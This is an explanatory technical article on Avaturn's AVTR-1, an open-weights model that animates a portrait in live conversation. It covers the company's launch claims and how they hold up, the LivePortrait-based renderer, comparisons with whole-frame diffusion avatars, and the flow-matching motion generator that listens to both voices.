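# AVTR-1: Avaturn's open-weights model for real-time conversational avatars

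## What Avaturn released and what it claimed

AVTR-1 is an AI model that animates a human face, called an avatar, during a live conversation. It takes one portrait photo and two audio streams, the avatar's speech and the user's speech, and produces video at 25 frames per second. It keeps producing video while the avatar is silent, so the face can react as the user talks. Avaturn, a company in San Francisco, released AVTR-1 on 26 May 2026. The company's technical report, *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026), described the full design that September. It calls the avatar's speech "self audio" and the user's speech "other audio".

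### From selfies to live faces

Avaturn's legal name is Goodsize Inc. A startup directory, *Goodsize Inc. (In3D, Avaturn)*, lists the company's founding year as 2019 and the co-founders as Sergei Sherman, now chief executive; Ekaterina Ulianova; Dmitry Ulyanov; and Vadim Lebedev, also the last author of the technical report. Avaturn's earlier products made 3D characters. Its phone app, in3D, builds one from a video selfie in about a minute. Its web service, described in *Personalize any experience With Realistic Avatars*, makes one from a selfie and exports it to games and 3D software. Sherman wrote on the product-launch site Product Hunt that more than 20,000 developers had used the web service.

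A game character of this kind is a puppet, and the game supplies its movements. A character in a live conversation needs movements that fit speech nobody has heard yet. Avaturn first sold a "Text-to-Face" service, which Avaturn documented as a way to connect GPT models to a talking face streamed over the web. On 13 November 2025 it launched a new avatar product, Avaturn Live, after what Sherman described as two years of research in "submarine mode". The pitch was already active listening, along with "9X faster" generation and four times the expressive range. (Faster than what? When somebody asked six months later, an Avaturn representative answered that the comparison was with an offline generator that does not run in real time.)

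AVTR-1 was the second launch under the Avaturn Live name, and the first in which the company gave the model away. Product Hunt's *Avaturn Live* page dates the launch to 26 May 2026. The model files went up about a day earlier on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to the activity log in *Vsevolod Poletaev*, the profile there of one of the report's authors.

Little seems to have changed since launch. On launch day, the model card (the page that accompanies the files), Avaturn Live's *AVTR-1*, introduced a "flow-matching-based autoregressive model for live dialogue". By 8 June its opening read "open source real time avatar model" instead, but the wording of the licence section had not changed. Hugging Face also logged an update to the files around 30 May, which may just be that edit. The launch post promised examples with Cartesia and Pipecat, two voice-AI projects, whereas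 the September report lists ready-made connections to Cartesia and OpenAI. This could reflect new code or just a new description of the old code. There was no sign of a successor model by early December 2026.

The May launch finished sixth on Product Hunt's daily ranking with 178 upvotes, according to hunted.space's *AVTR-1 Real-Time Open Weights Model*. The November product finished fourth with 316 upvotes, according to the same site's *AI avatars 9X faster, 4X expressive range w/, human fidelity*. The model card showed 781 downloads in the month to 8 June. By the end of August, an outside developer had published *AVTR-1 pre-built TensorRT engines (RTX 40-series)* on Hugging Face, a precompiled version for one generation of gaming cards that also runs on Windows.

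### What is in the package

The release has four parts. The first is the trained weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. They cover a 153-million-parameter motion generator that predicts how the head and face should move, an audio encoder that prepares sound for it, and a smaller network that cuts the person out from the background. The second part is the renderer, the software that runs the motion generator and turns its output into video frames. The third is the streamer, which connects the user, the renderer and the system that supplies the avatar's voice, and keeps sound and picture synchronized. The fourth is a set of reference avatars, made up of default portraits and backgrounds. On launch day, an Avaturn representative confirmed in Product Hunt's *AVTR-1 Real-Time Open Weights Model* thread that users can also create new characters.

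The weights and portraits are on Hugging Face, and the code is on GitHub. Avaturn built the renderer on LivePortrait, an open portrait-animation model that the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in 2024, and the installation downloads LivePortrait's files from a third party's repository. Avaturn kept its training videos private. It still sells access to a hosted version for customers who would rather not run their own graphics processors.

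AVTR-1 is an open-weights model, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without a connection to Avaturn. Open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or permission to sell copies. Each part of AVTR-1 has its own licence, which sets out what users may do with it.

### Talking heads, listeners and pasted mouths

Most systems that animate a portrait are talking-head generators, which move a face using only that person's own speech. Given a photo of a newsreader and a recording of a weather forecast, such a system returns a video of the newsreader reading the forecast. It has no input for anyone else's voice, so during a conversation it receives silence whenever the user is talking. It may still produce plausible blinks and small head movements, but they aren't based on what the user is saying.

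AVTR-1 is a dyadic system, meaning that it animates one participant in a two-person conversation using the audio of both. The avatar can therefore react to what the other person says, much as a friend on a video call winces on hearing about a trip to the dentist.

Avaturn also describes the model as duplex, which means it can take in the user's speech and produce output at the same time. This matters for avatars because people murmur agreement, laugh, and start their next sentence before the other person has finished. A system that alternates between talking and listening has to ignore some of this or switch awkwardly in the middle.

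In the launch post, Sherman criticised an older and cheaper method, in which an operator films a person sitting quietly, then loops the clip while a model draws a moving mouth over it. The documentation of LiveTalking, a software package for streaming avatars, describes this method. The input must be a silent video with the mouth closed, and a lip-synchronisation model such as MuseTalk adds the mouth movements afterwards. The method is attractive because the model has to generate only a small patch of each frame, and the rest looks good because it is real footage.

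The drawback is that everything outside the patch was fixed when the clip was filmed. If the person smiled eight seconds into the clip, the avatar smiles at the same point, even if the user has just mentioned a funeral. Chris Messina, who submitted AVTR-1 to Product Hunt, called these avatars "mouths on a timer", and Sherman had complained in November about the "looped smile" that gives them away.

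Sherman wrote that "real-time avatars" had meant this method for three years. That may be true of the products Avaturn was competing with, but it is not true of the research. By 2026 several groups had published models that animate a head from a single portrait, some of them fast enough for live use. Kravtsov and colleagues compare AVTR-1 with six such systems, two of which are dyadic.

### One exchange, from microphone to face

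AVTR-1 provides a face for a voice agent, an external system that interprets what the user says and produces the spoken reply. For example, when a caller asks a pharmacy's automated phone line whether a prescription is ready, a voice agent looks up the answer and speaks it. The streamer includes adapters for two commercial voice agents, the OpenAI Realtime API and Cartesia Line.

Suppose a traveller says to an airline's avatar, "I missed my connection and I have to be in Lisbon tonight."

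The traveller's browser sends the sound to the streamer over the kind of connection used for web video calls. The streamer passes it to the voice agent, which uses it to compose an answer, and to the renderer, which receives it as "other audio". The avatar has not replied yet, so its "self audio" is silence. The streamer still requests more video from the renderer five times a second, so that the avatar keeps moving while it listens, as a person on a call would.

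Each request produces one chunk of five frames, generated together, which is 200 milliseconds of video. The renderer first runs the audio encoder, which converts both streams of sound into numerical features. The motion generator then predicts the next five frames of movement from these features, the last three seconds of the avatar's motion, and measurements of the face in the photo. It describes each frame with 42 numbers, which cover the rotation of the head and the positions of the brow, eyes and mouth. The rest of the renderer warps the portrait to match those numbers and draws the frames.

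When the voice agent decides that the traveller has finished speaking, it starts sending a reply: "I'm sorry, let me look for a later flight." The reply arrives in fragments of uneven length, at irregular intervals. The streamer cuts them into equal pieces and passes them to the renderer two at a time. The present window holds the 200 milliseconds of speech to animate now, and the future window holds the next 205 milliseconds. The model needs to look ahead to synchronise the lips, but this adds some delay.

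The self audio now carries the apology, and the other audio carries any sound the traveller makes in the meantime, such as a sigh. The renderer returns frames one by one. The streamer attaches 40 milliseconds of the avatar's speech to each frame and sends both out together at a steady 25 frames per second. If the traveller interrupts with "no, not a later flight, a train", the voice agent signals an interruption. The streamer then discards the speech it has not yet committed to the renderer, and the avatar stops talking once the speech already in the pipeline has played.

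The voice agent determines what the avatar says and when it starts and stops talking. AVTR-1 generates the face and keeps it in time with the voice agent. When an avatar says something sympathetic, the words come from the voice agent and AVTR-1 supplies only the matching expression.

### The launch claims

Sherman made most of the company's claims in the launch post on Product Hunt's *AVTR-1 Real-Time Open Weights Model* page, and colleagues added to them in the replies. They were:

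- AVTR-1 "sets a new state of the art on key benchmarks". Sherman did not name the benchmarks in the post. The product description above it went further and called AVTR-1 the best real-time avatar model in the world. In a reply, an Avaturn representative wrote that the results match or exceed those of proprietary competitors.
- The model generates the whole face, every pixel from the top of the head to the chin, in real time and frame by frame, with no recorded clip underneath.
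- The avatar listens actively and emotionally. Its face responds to the user's words and tone as they arrive, and Sherman's example was precise: the brow lifts at the third word because the user sounded surprised at the third word, without waiting for the sentence to end. Messina, describing a walk-through with Sherman, wrote that the expression also follows changes in meaning.
- The system runs at "sub-200ms end-to-end" on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or a 4060, a consumer gaming card. When a commenter asked for real end-to-end figures, an Avaturn representative put generation alone at 80 to 90 milliseconds and the model's side of the pipeline at 300, most of it spent waiting for enough audio. The voice agent and the network come on top of that.
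- AVTR-1 is open source with open weights and costs nothing to use. The post itself set a limit: free for personal use, for research, and for commercial use by businesses with less than $10 million in annual revenue.
- The streamer accepts any other open-weights real-time video model as a drop-in replacement for AVTR-1, and the reference avatars are cleared for use and ready to deploy.

Sherman also listed a technical report and "reproducible benchmarks" as available that day. The company deliberately held back a public leaderboard for real-time avatars. Sherman argued that the field needs one that no single vendor controls, and invited competitors and researchers to help build it.

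## How one photo becomes a moving face

AVTR-1's motion generator outputs 42 numbers for each frame, not pixels. LivePortrait, the open model behind the renderer, combines those numbers with the photo to make each picture. This split helps explain why the avatar can run on a gaming card and why it never raises its shoulders.

### Separating the face from its movements

*LivePortrait* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a slightly different task. The user supplies a portrait and a "driving" video of somebody else, and the model makes the portrait copy that person's movements. To do this, the model has to separate a person's appearance from their movements. Otherwise, the portrait would take on the shape of the other person's nose as well as their smile.

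Two networks separate the face's appearance from its motion. The appearance extractor converts the photo into a feature volume, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that encodes how the face looks at each location. The motion extractor represents the pose and expression with 21 keypoints, which are points in 3D space that move with the face.

The keypoints are "implicit", meaning that nobody labelled them, and they need not sit on features such as the corners of the mouth or the tip of the nose. The model learned their positions in training because they helped it reproduce real video. Keypoints learned this way tend to miss small movements. In face vid2vid, the 2021 video-call method that LivePortrait builds on, the eyes always pointed the same way as the head, so a face could not glance sideways. LivePortrait fixed this by tying some of the keypoints to ten ordinary landmarks around the eyes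 and lips during training.

One equation puts the keypoints where they should be in a new frame:

$$x_d = s\,(x_c R + \delta) + t$$

- $x_c$ holds the canonical keypoints, 21 points with three coordinates each. They give the shape of this person's face when it looks straight ahead with a neutral expression.
- $R$ is the rotation of the head.
- $\delta$ holds the expression deformations, which shift each of the 21 points to make a smile, a frown or a blink.
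- $s$ is the scale, or how large the head appears.
- $t$ is the translation, which moves the whole head within the picture.
- $x_d$ is the result, the 21 points in their new positions.

Suppose one keypoint starts at (0.30, 0, 0), just right of the centre of the face. Turning the head by 20 degrees moves it to about (0.28, 0, 0.10). A smile then adds (0.02, 0.03, 0), giving (0.30, 0.03, 0.10). Scaling by 1.5 gives (0.45, 0.045, 0.15), and translating by (0.10, 0, 0) moves the point to (0.55, 0.045, 0.15). The same calculation applies to the other 20 points.

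The equation rotates the face before adding the expression. Guo and colleagues considered the reverse order, but found that it gave the expressions too much freedom and made textures flicker when one person's movements drove another person's face.

Their choice makes motion harder to predict, because the same smile has different values of $\delta$ depending on which way the head is pointing. Kravtsov and colleagues therefore convert the deformations into the head's own frame of reference, as $\delta R^T$, before training on them. A smile then has the same values whether the avatar faces the camera or looks away. Multiplying by $R$ recovers the original values, so LivePortrait's networks need no changes.

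### Forty-two numbers per frame

AVTR-1 predicts only some of the quantities in the equation. It takes the rest from the photo at the start and never changes them.

| Quantity | Numbers | Where AVTR-1 gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Head rotation | 3 | Predicted for every frame |
| Expression: brow, eyes and mouth | 39 | Predicted for every frame |
| Expression: remaining coordinates | 24 | Photo |
| Canonical keypoints | 63 | Photo |
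| Scale | 1 | Photo |
| Translation | 3 | Photo |

Avaturn stores the rotation as an axis-angle vector, which takes three numbers. The vector's direction is the axis the head turns around, and its length is the size of the turn. The 39 expression numbers come from a full set of 63, three coordinates for each of the 21 keypoints. Kravtsov and colleagues also rescale all 42 numbers by their average and spread in the training data, so that zero represents the average and large eyebrow movements don't outweigh small eyelid ones.

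The avatar can turn, tilt and nod its head, but it can't lean towards the camera because scale is fixed, or shift across the frame because translation is fixed. People on real video calls make both movements all the time.

LivePortrait normally measures how much each frame of a driving video differs from the first frame, then applies that change to the portrait. This keeps the driver's own features, such as naturally high eyebrows, from carrying over to the portrait. AVTR-1 has no driving video, so its predictions go straight into the equation. To make them suit the face, Kravtsov and colleagues give the motion generator 129 measurements from the photo: the head's rotation, the canonical keypoints and the full starting expression.

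The motion generator predicts 42 numbers per frame, or 210 for a chunk of five frames. LivePortrait's output is 512 pixels square, so five frames contain 1,310,720 pixels, about 6,200 for each predicted number.

AVTR-1 can be small mainly because its motion generator doesn't have to model skin, hair or lighting, and the network that does only has to redraw a face it is given.

### From numbers to frames

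When a session starts, a face detector and two landmark models find the face in the portrait and mark out a crop around it. LivePortrait's motion extractor measures the pose and expression in the photo, and its appearance extractor builds the feature volume. The renderer caches these results, the original photo, and the information it needs to put the crop back. It doesn't repeat these steps during the conversation.

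Each chunk of motion then gives the renderer five sets of 21 keypoints. A stitching network first compares them with the photo's keypoints and makes small corrections. The head crop includes part of the shoulders, which would otherwise move with the head and no longer line up with the rest of the photo. Guo and colleagues trained the network by penalising changes to the shoulder pixels. When they switched it off, their examples showed an obvious break at the shoulders.

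In the next step, warping, a network uses the old and new keypoints to estimate a flow field, which specifies where in the cached feature volume each part of the new frame should come from. If the mouth corner has moved up and outwards, warping moves its features from the old position to the new one. The volume has depth, which helps when the head turns and the nose starts to cover part of the far cheek.

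The decoder converts the warped features into a picture. LivePortrait takes a face crop of 256 × 256 pixels and outputs one of 512 × 512, so the decoder has to add detail that was not in the input. A very sharp portrait should therefore improve the avatar's jacket more than its face.

The renderer then pastes the new head into the full photo. A mask, which ships with AVTR-1 as an image file, controls where the generated crop ends and the original photo begins.

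Finally, MODNet cuts the person out from the background. It estimates an opacity α for every pixel, from 0 for pure background to 1 for pure person, and the renderer blends the two:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \times \text{avatar} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{new background}$$

The values in between are for places like the edge of the hair, where one pixel contains both avatar and background. The blend lets a developer put the same avatar in an office or in front of a plain wall.

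The networks that do this are small. In the precompiled version that an outside developer posted on Hugging Face, the decoder is 108 MB, the warping network 99 MB, MODNet 17 MB and the stitching network 0.4 MB. Together they are less than half the size of the audio encoder. LivePortrait is also fast. Guo and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, while video at 25 frames per second allows 40 milliseconds per frame.

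### Is every pixel generated?

Sherman says in the Product Hunt launch post that AVTR-1 generates every pixel of the face. This is true, because the decoder redraws the whole crop for every frame.

The inside of the mouth is the clearest example of the decoder adding what the photo lacks. If the portrait's lips are closed, there are no teeth to move, so the decoder has to generate them from what it learned in training. Guo and colleagues found that LivePortrait even generates a tongue when the lips open wide.

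Most of what the viewer sees in the face comes from the photo, and the only new information in each frame is the 42 numbers. The process can fairly be described as redrawing a photo in a new position, though the word "generated" can suggest more than that.

The renderer generates only the head crop. The rest of the portrait, including the lower shoulders and clothes, comes directly from the photo and is the same in every frame. The replacement background is also a still image. The claim in the product description above Sherman's post that "every frame is generated" is true only of the head crop.

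AVTR-1 pastes a generated head onto a photo, which resembles the pasted mouths Sherman complained about. It differs in that the generated part includes the whole expression.

AVTR-1's avatar has a lively face, but its body doesn't move. It lacks the small movements of real footage, which shows a person breathing and shifting in their seat even when it is looped.

### What one photo can't supply

The renderer rearranges what the photo shows and invents the rest. The decoder can convincingly fill in the extra bit of cheek exposed by a small turn of the head, but a large turn exposes an ear and the side of the head, and the decoder has to guess what they look like. Guo and colleagues list large differences in pose as a weakness of LivePortrait.

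The motion generator has a similar restriction because of its training data. Kravtsov and colleagues had human annotators select only videos that showed both faces from the front or at a slight angle, with nothing in the way, so the generator did not train on profile views.

Kravtsov and colleagues write on the model card that AVTR-1 is designed for near-frontal portraits, and that unusual poses, extreme head angles and occlusions (anything covering part of the face) can reduce quality. The appearance extractor has no separate category for hands, so if the portrait shows a hand resting against the chin, the fingers go into the feature volume with everything else and would presumably stretch whenever the mouth opens.

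According to the card, the last step, cutting the person out from the background, may work less well for combinations of lighting and skin tone that are rare in the training data. Neither the card nor the technical report gives measurements, so it's hard to know how large the difference is or who would notice it.

Guo and colleagues found that LivePortrait's output also sometimes jitters when the driving video contains large shoulder movements. AVTR-1 should mostly avoid this problem because it doesn't use a driving video during a conversation.

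The biggest limit is that none of the 42 numbers describes a shoulder, an arm or a hand. If a voice agent playing a fitness coach says "lift your arms like this", the avatar's lips will move well but its arms will stay still. Avaturn would need a different motion representation and a different renderer to change that, because no choice of photo or background can.

### Generating the whole frame

The main alternative drops the keypoints and has a large video model generate the entire picture. Such systems are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in several steps until a video remains.

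They generate a compressed version of the video rather than raw pixels, and a decoder expands it. The ratio of 6,200 pixels to one motion number therefore exaggerates how much less AVTR-1 has to generate. But the compressed version still has to encode appearance and motion together, and Kravtsov and colleagues chose their 42 numbers partly to avoid that.

Two systems from 2025 built on this approach. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 14-billion-parameter diffusion model to stream video from a person's speech. *StreamAvatar* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 5-billion-parameter video model and trains it to generate a person both talking and listening.

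| | AVTR-1 | Live Avatar | StreamAvatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 153 million parameters, motion only | 14 billion | Built on a 5-billion-parameter model |
| What moves | Head, brow, eyes and mouth | Face and body | Face, hands and body |
| Audio input | Both people | The avatar only | Both people |
| Generated picture | 512 × 512 head, pasted into a photo | 720 × 400 full frame | 720p full frame |
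| Hardware for live video | One RTX 4060 Ti | Five H800s | Two H800s |
| Reported delay | 0.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The H800 is a data-centre processor, while the RTX 4060 Ti is a mid-range gaming card. The delays are not quite comparable, because each group measured its own system in its own way. AVTR-1's figure covers only the time from a request to the first frame, not the wait for enough audio. But the gap between a tenth of a second and nearly three seconds is too big to be explained by differences in what was measured.

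With the extra hardware, StreamAvatar also animates the body, gesturing while it talks and changing posture while it listens. Sun and colleagues compared it on 50 videos with OmniAvatar, which only handles talking and received silence during the listening parts. StreamAvatar's hands and body moved far more during those parts, with a variance of 16.2 against 4.5 for the hands and 15.9 against 6.1 for the body. These figures measure how much the avatar moved, not whether its gestures suited the conversation, so an avatar that fidgeted at random would also score well.

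A whole-frame model also redraws the clothes and the scene. Unlike AVTR-1, it can in principle make a sleeve crease when an arm bends, or make a shadow follow the person who casts it.

The drawback is that the model can make mistakes in anything it redraws. Guo and colleagues compared LivePortrait with several diffusion models of the time and found a statue that disappeared partway through a video, a red banner that came and went, and patterns that changed on people's clothes. Hands are also difficult. Sun and colleagues saw blurred hands and teeth after compressing their model to three denoising steps, and added a second stage of training to repair them. The still photo around AVTR-1's moving face may be dull, but objects in it stay in place.

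Guo and colleagues also found some results in favour of diffusion. When one person's movements drove another person's portrait, a diffusion model called AniPortrait produced more realistic frames on one set of test videos, by a standard statistical measure. Another, X-Portrait, was better at preserving the portrait's identity. It scored 0.58 on that set against LivePortrait's 0.39, and 0.59 against 0.26 on a second set. LivePortrait was better at directing the eyes, with an average error of about 15 degrees against X-Portrait's 21 on the first set. So a warped face doesn't automatically look more like its owner, at least when the motion comes from somebody else. (AVTR-1's motion comes from a model trained on many other people, which is not quite the same situation.)

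Long conversations used to be another strong argument for warping. A whole-frame model usually builds new frames on its own earlier output, so small errors in colour or facial features can accumulate until the avatar looks like a different person. AVTR-1's movements also depend on earlier predictions and could go wrong over an hour, but its renderer uses the same cached features of the original face for every frame.

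Drift was a serious problem for some whole-frame models. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OmniAvatar's image-quality score was 4.49 on clips of about ten seconds but 2.86 on videos of more than five minutes. Live Avatar and StreamAvatar address drift by keeping a reference frame permanently available to the model, which seems to work well. When Huang and colleagues ran Live Avatar for 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, its score was 4.72 at the start and 4.71 at the end. On this evidence, drift is no longer a good reason to rule out whole-frame generation.

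Live Avatar still needs a lot of computing power. On a single H800 GPU, it produces about five frames per second. To reach 20, Huang and colleagues had four GPUs each perform one denoising step and a fifth decode the result. This raises the frame rate, but the first frame still has to pass through all five GPUs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reduce the initial delay and that this limits how responsive the avatar can be.

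StreamAvatar, by Sun and colleagues, needs fewer processors, but decoding the compressed video takes more than half of its processing time. AVTR-1 uses LivePortrait's small decoder for this step instead.

If every caller needs a separate set of processors, 100 simultaneous callers would require 500 H800s for Live Avatar or 200 for StreamAvatar. Live Avatar's 14 billion parameters also take up 28 GB of memory at two bytes each, while all of AVTR-1's compiled networks total about 1.1 GB. These requirements make AVTR-1 the only realistic option of the three for someone with a gaming PC.

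It is harder to say whether viewers would miss the body. The closest evidence is a blind study by Huang and colleagues, in which 20 people rated Live Avatar and six other systems out of 100. AVTR-1 was not included, but the study did include Ditto, a talking-head generator with 200 million parameters. AVTR-1 downloads its LivePortrait files from Ditto's repository. Ditto scored 90 for consistency against Live Avatar's 91, 78 for naturalness against 86, and 41 for synchronisation against 81.

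Synchronisation here meant how well the whole performance, including gestures and changes of posture, fitted the speech. This puts a model that moves only a head at a disadvantage, especially as the test videos included half-body and full-body shots. Ditto's lip movements also scored lower, which probably explains part of the gap. The result is a poor guide to how AVTR-1 would look in a close-up, where the hands are out of frame. It does suggest that a moving head on a still body would look wrong to most people when the presenter stands in full view.

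## How the model turns two voices into motion

AVTR-1's motion generator produces 210 numbers for each five-frame chunk, whether or not the avatar is talking. The renderer uses these numbers to move the head, so their quality limits how well the head moves.

Talking is easier to animate than listening, because the sound largely determines the shape of the mouth (a "p" needs closed lips), while a listener can react in many ways. If the user says "so I got the job", the avatar could reasonably nod, smile, raise its eyebrows or just blink. A network trained to give a single best guess tends to average the reasonable reactions, and averaging many different head movements leaves the head almost still.

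Chen and Liu (2025) tested this in *DyStream*, using their own dyadic system, one of the two that Avaturn later compared with AVTR-1. They removed the random part of the model, so that it predicted each frame directly. The variance of its listeners' expressions fell from 0.275 to 0.246, and a diversity score for their head poses fell from 3.07 to 2.90. The lip-synchronisation score fell proportionally less, from 8.14 to 7.87. The drops are modest, but randomness seems to help listeners more than speakers.

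AVTR-1 also starts from random numbers. It turns them into motion with flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate whole frames.

### From noise to movement

Take a real five-frame chunk of motion from the training data, $m$, and a list of random numbers of the same length, $\epsilon$. Flow matching mixes the two:

$$m_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,m$$

Here $t$ measures progress from noise to motion, and has nothing to do with time in the video. At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, at $t = 1$ it is the real motion, and at $t = 0.5$ it is half of each. As $t$ grows, the mixture travels in a straight line at constant speed, so its velocity is always the same:

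$$\frac{dm_t}{dt} = m - \epsilon$$

During training, the network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the conversation's audio, and learns to predict this velocity. To generate new motion, the renderer starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction the network predicts.

One step would be enough if the network's predictions were perfectly constant, but they vary because the network isn't given the destination. *Isokinetic Flow Matching for Pathwise Straightening of Generative Flows* (2026) explains that many training paths pass close to the same point on their way to different motions, and the network learns the average of their velocities. The route that follows these averages can bend, even though each training path is straight.

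AVTR-1 therefore takes four steps and predicts a new velocity at each one. Using Euler's method, it multiplies the velocity by the length of the step and adds the result to the current value. Flow matching suits a live system because its paths curve less than those of older diffusion methods, so it needs fewer steps, according to *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of random processes.

The table follows one of the 210 numbers, say an eyebrow coordinate, through four equal steps. All the values are invented.

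| Step | $t$ at the start | Current value | Predicted velocity | Change (velocity × 0.25) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.80 | 1.20 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The eyebrow ends at 0.15, slightly above its average position in the training data, which is zero.

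If the renderer had followed the first velocity all the way, the eyebrow would have ended at −0.80 + 1.20 = 0.40. Pure noise contains no information about which motion will come out of it, so the best first prediction points to the average of all plausible motions. A single large step would therefore end near 0.40 from any starting noise, producing the same bland average. The later steps make the result depend on the starting noise. Starting at 0.50 instead of −0.80 might have led to a higher eyebrow and, since the network processes all 210 numbers together, to eyes and a head angle that go with it.

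More steps give diminishing returns, at least for the lips. When Chen and Liu varied the number of steps in DyStream, the lip-synchronisation score was 7.17 with one step, 7.37 with five and 7.39 with ten, while the frame rate fell from 38 to 29 to 22 frames per second. The average answer is already nearly right for lips, so this test probably understates how much extra steps improve a listener's motion.

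### Inside the network

The network that predicts the velocity is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It represents each of the five frames as a list of 512 numbers and updates the lists in 18 layers, mainly through attention. For each frame, the network assigns weights to a set of other items, such as moments of sound, and adds a weighted average of them to the frame's list. The weights in each attention operation sum to 1.

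In each layer, the five frames first exchange information, then the layer adds information from outside the chunk, and finally a small network processes each frame separately. All three steps depend on $t$, so the same layer can treat nearly pure noise differently from nearly finished motion.

The outside information consists of:

- the avatar's last 75 frames of motion, or three seconds, which the model splits into the last 5 and the earlier 70
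- self audio, with features for 75 past, 5 present and 5 future frames
- other audio, over the same 85 frames
- the reference, 129 measurements of the face in the photo, which stay the same throughout the conversation.

The sound features come from HuBERT, a speech network that converts the sound for each frame into 1,024 numbers. A small two-layer encoder for each voice then prepares them for the Transformer.

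Kravtsov and colleagues write the contribution of all these inputs to layer $\ell$ as a sum:

$$\Delta H^{(\ell)} = b_{\text{past}}\left(A^{(\ell)}_{\text{far}} + A^{(\ell)}_{\text{near}}\right) + b_{\text{self}}A^{(\ell)}_{\text{self}} + b_{\text{other}}A^{(\ell)}_{\text{other}} + b_{\text{ref}}R^{(\ell)}$$

Each $A$ is the result of a separate attention operation: one over the earlier 70 frames of motion, one over the last 5, and one over each voice. $R$ comes from a small network that processes the reference. Each $b$ is 1 to include an input and 0 to leave it out. The two stretches of past motion share the same $b$.

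The model uses a separate attention path for each input, so the weights for each input sum to 1 on their own, and putting weight on past motion takes none away from the sound. A single attention operation would be simpler, but 75 frames of motion and 170 frames of sound would then have to share one total of 1. Past motion is a very good predictor of the next few frames, since a head rarely moves far in 40 milliseconds. The easiest thing for the network to learn would be to put most of the weight on motion and little on the user's voice.

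The split between recent and earlier motion probably has a similar purpose. The last five frames are only a fifteenth of the history, but the new chunk has to continue from them without a jump.

*UniLS* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles the voices similarly. It animates 3D faces from two audio tracks, and each of its blocks has one attention layer for the avatar's voice and another for the other person's.

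AVTR-1 also updates only the five frames in the current chunk, because the 75 past frames have already been on screen. The network compares each of the five with all 80 frames, which makes 400 pairs. Updating the past frames in the same way would require 6,400 pairs. Avaturn's software can prepare the outside inputs once per chunk and run only the rest of the network for each of the four steps.

A smaller refinement deals with another side effect of weights that sum to 1. When a frame has nothing useful to get from the others, its weights must still add up to 1, so Transformers often learn to concentrate them on one arbitrary item. In AVTR-1, each part of the exchange between frames has a learned gate that can shrink its result towards zero, a technique from language models.

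The fixed windows give the model a short memory. If a user spends twenty seconds telling a sad story, by the end the model has audio from only the last three seconds. Anything earlier can affect it only through the avatar's own recent motion, which could carry a sombre expression forward from chunk to chunk.

### Weighing the two voices

The training videos had both people's voices on one track. Avaturn separated them with software, but a trace of one voice often remains in the other's stream. This would be a particular problem for the mouth, because the model may learn to move a listener's lips to the speaker's words.

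Kravtsov and colleagues added a gate to reduce this. It computes weights between 0 and 1 from both streams, then multiplies the self-audio features by those weights and the other-audio features by one minus the weights. A weight of 0.9 keeps 90% of a self-audio feature and 10% of the matching other-audio feature. The two streams stay separate, so the gate changes the strength of each voice without blending them.

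During training, a speech detector marked frames where only one person was clearly talking. In those frames, an extra training objective pushed the average weight towards 1 when the speaker was the person the model was animating, and towards 0 when it was the other person. The detector isn't needed in a live conversation, because the gate has learned to estimate the weights from the sound alone. The frame-by-frame system in *ARIG* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead receives voice-activity signals as an input, and uses them to recognise interruptions, pauses and short bits of feedback.

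The gate is less necessary for live audio, since the user and the voice agent arrive on separate channels, but leakage could still occur if the user's microphone picks up the avatar through a loudspeaker. Because the weights are complementary, strengthening the avatar's voice weakens the user's. A possible drawback is that the avatar's face reacts less to a user's laugh when the avatar is speaking than when it is silent.

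### Turning up an input

An input may influence the result only faintly, even if it has its own path. Classifier-free guidance strengthens that influence by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without the input.

This works only if the model can run with inputs missing, which the switches allow. During training, Kravtsov and colleagues kept self audio, other audio and the reference for 45% of samples, dropped all three for 15%, and kept one or two of them for the remaining 40%. They dropped past motion separately, for a quarter of samples.

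In a live conversation, the model makes four predictions at each step. One uses only past motion, and the other three each add one input: self audio, other audio or the reference. Four steps therefore take 16 predictions, but the four in each step run as a batch.

Avaturn applies guidance separately to four regions: head rotation, brow, eyes and mouth. The last part of the network first converts its output into an intermediate list of numbers for each region. For region $q$, guidance combines the four versions of that list:

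$$\tilde{\ell}^{(q)} = \ell_p^{(q)} + w_{\text{self}}^{(q)}\left(\ell_{\text{self}}^{(q)} - \ell_p^{(q)}\right) + w_{\text{other}}^{(q)}\left(\ell_{\text{other}}^{(q)} - \ell_p^{(q)}\right) + w_{\text{ref}}^{(q)}\left(\ell_{\text{ref}}^{(q)} - \ell_p^{(q)}\right)$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the baseline from past motion alone, each term in brackets is the difference one input makes, and each $w$ is a guidance weight.

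Suppose one number in the mouth's list has a baseline of 0.10. Self audio raises it by 0.40, other audio by 0.10 and the reference by 0.02. With invented weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, the result is:

$$0.10 + 2(0.40) + 1.5(0.10) + 1(0.02) = 1.07$$

Without amplification, with every weight at 1, it would be 0.62.

Guidance changes the mixture of inputs rather than making the mouth open 70% wider, because the network next divides each region's list by its overall size. Doubling every number in the list would change nothing. In the example, self audio's share of the total rises from 65% to 75%, while other audio's share falls from 16% to 14%, even though its weight is 1.5. The effect depends on how the weights compare with each other, so a developer who wants a more responsive listener may need to turn the other inputs down as well as turning the user's voice up.

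Separate weights for each region would let the mouth follow the avatar's own speech closely while the brow took more from the user. The design allows this, but the released interface accepts only one weight per input and applies it to all four regions. Raising the weight of the user's voice to get livelier eyebrows therefore raises it for the lips too. A developer can change the weights during a conversation, for instance to give the user's voice more weight whenever the avatar is silent, because the precompiled version on Hugging Face takes them as inputs with every request.

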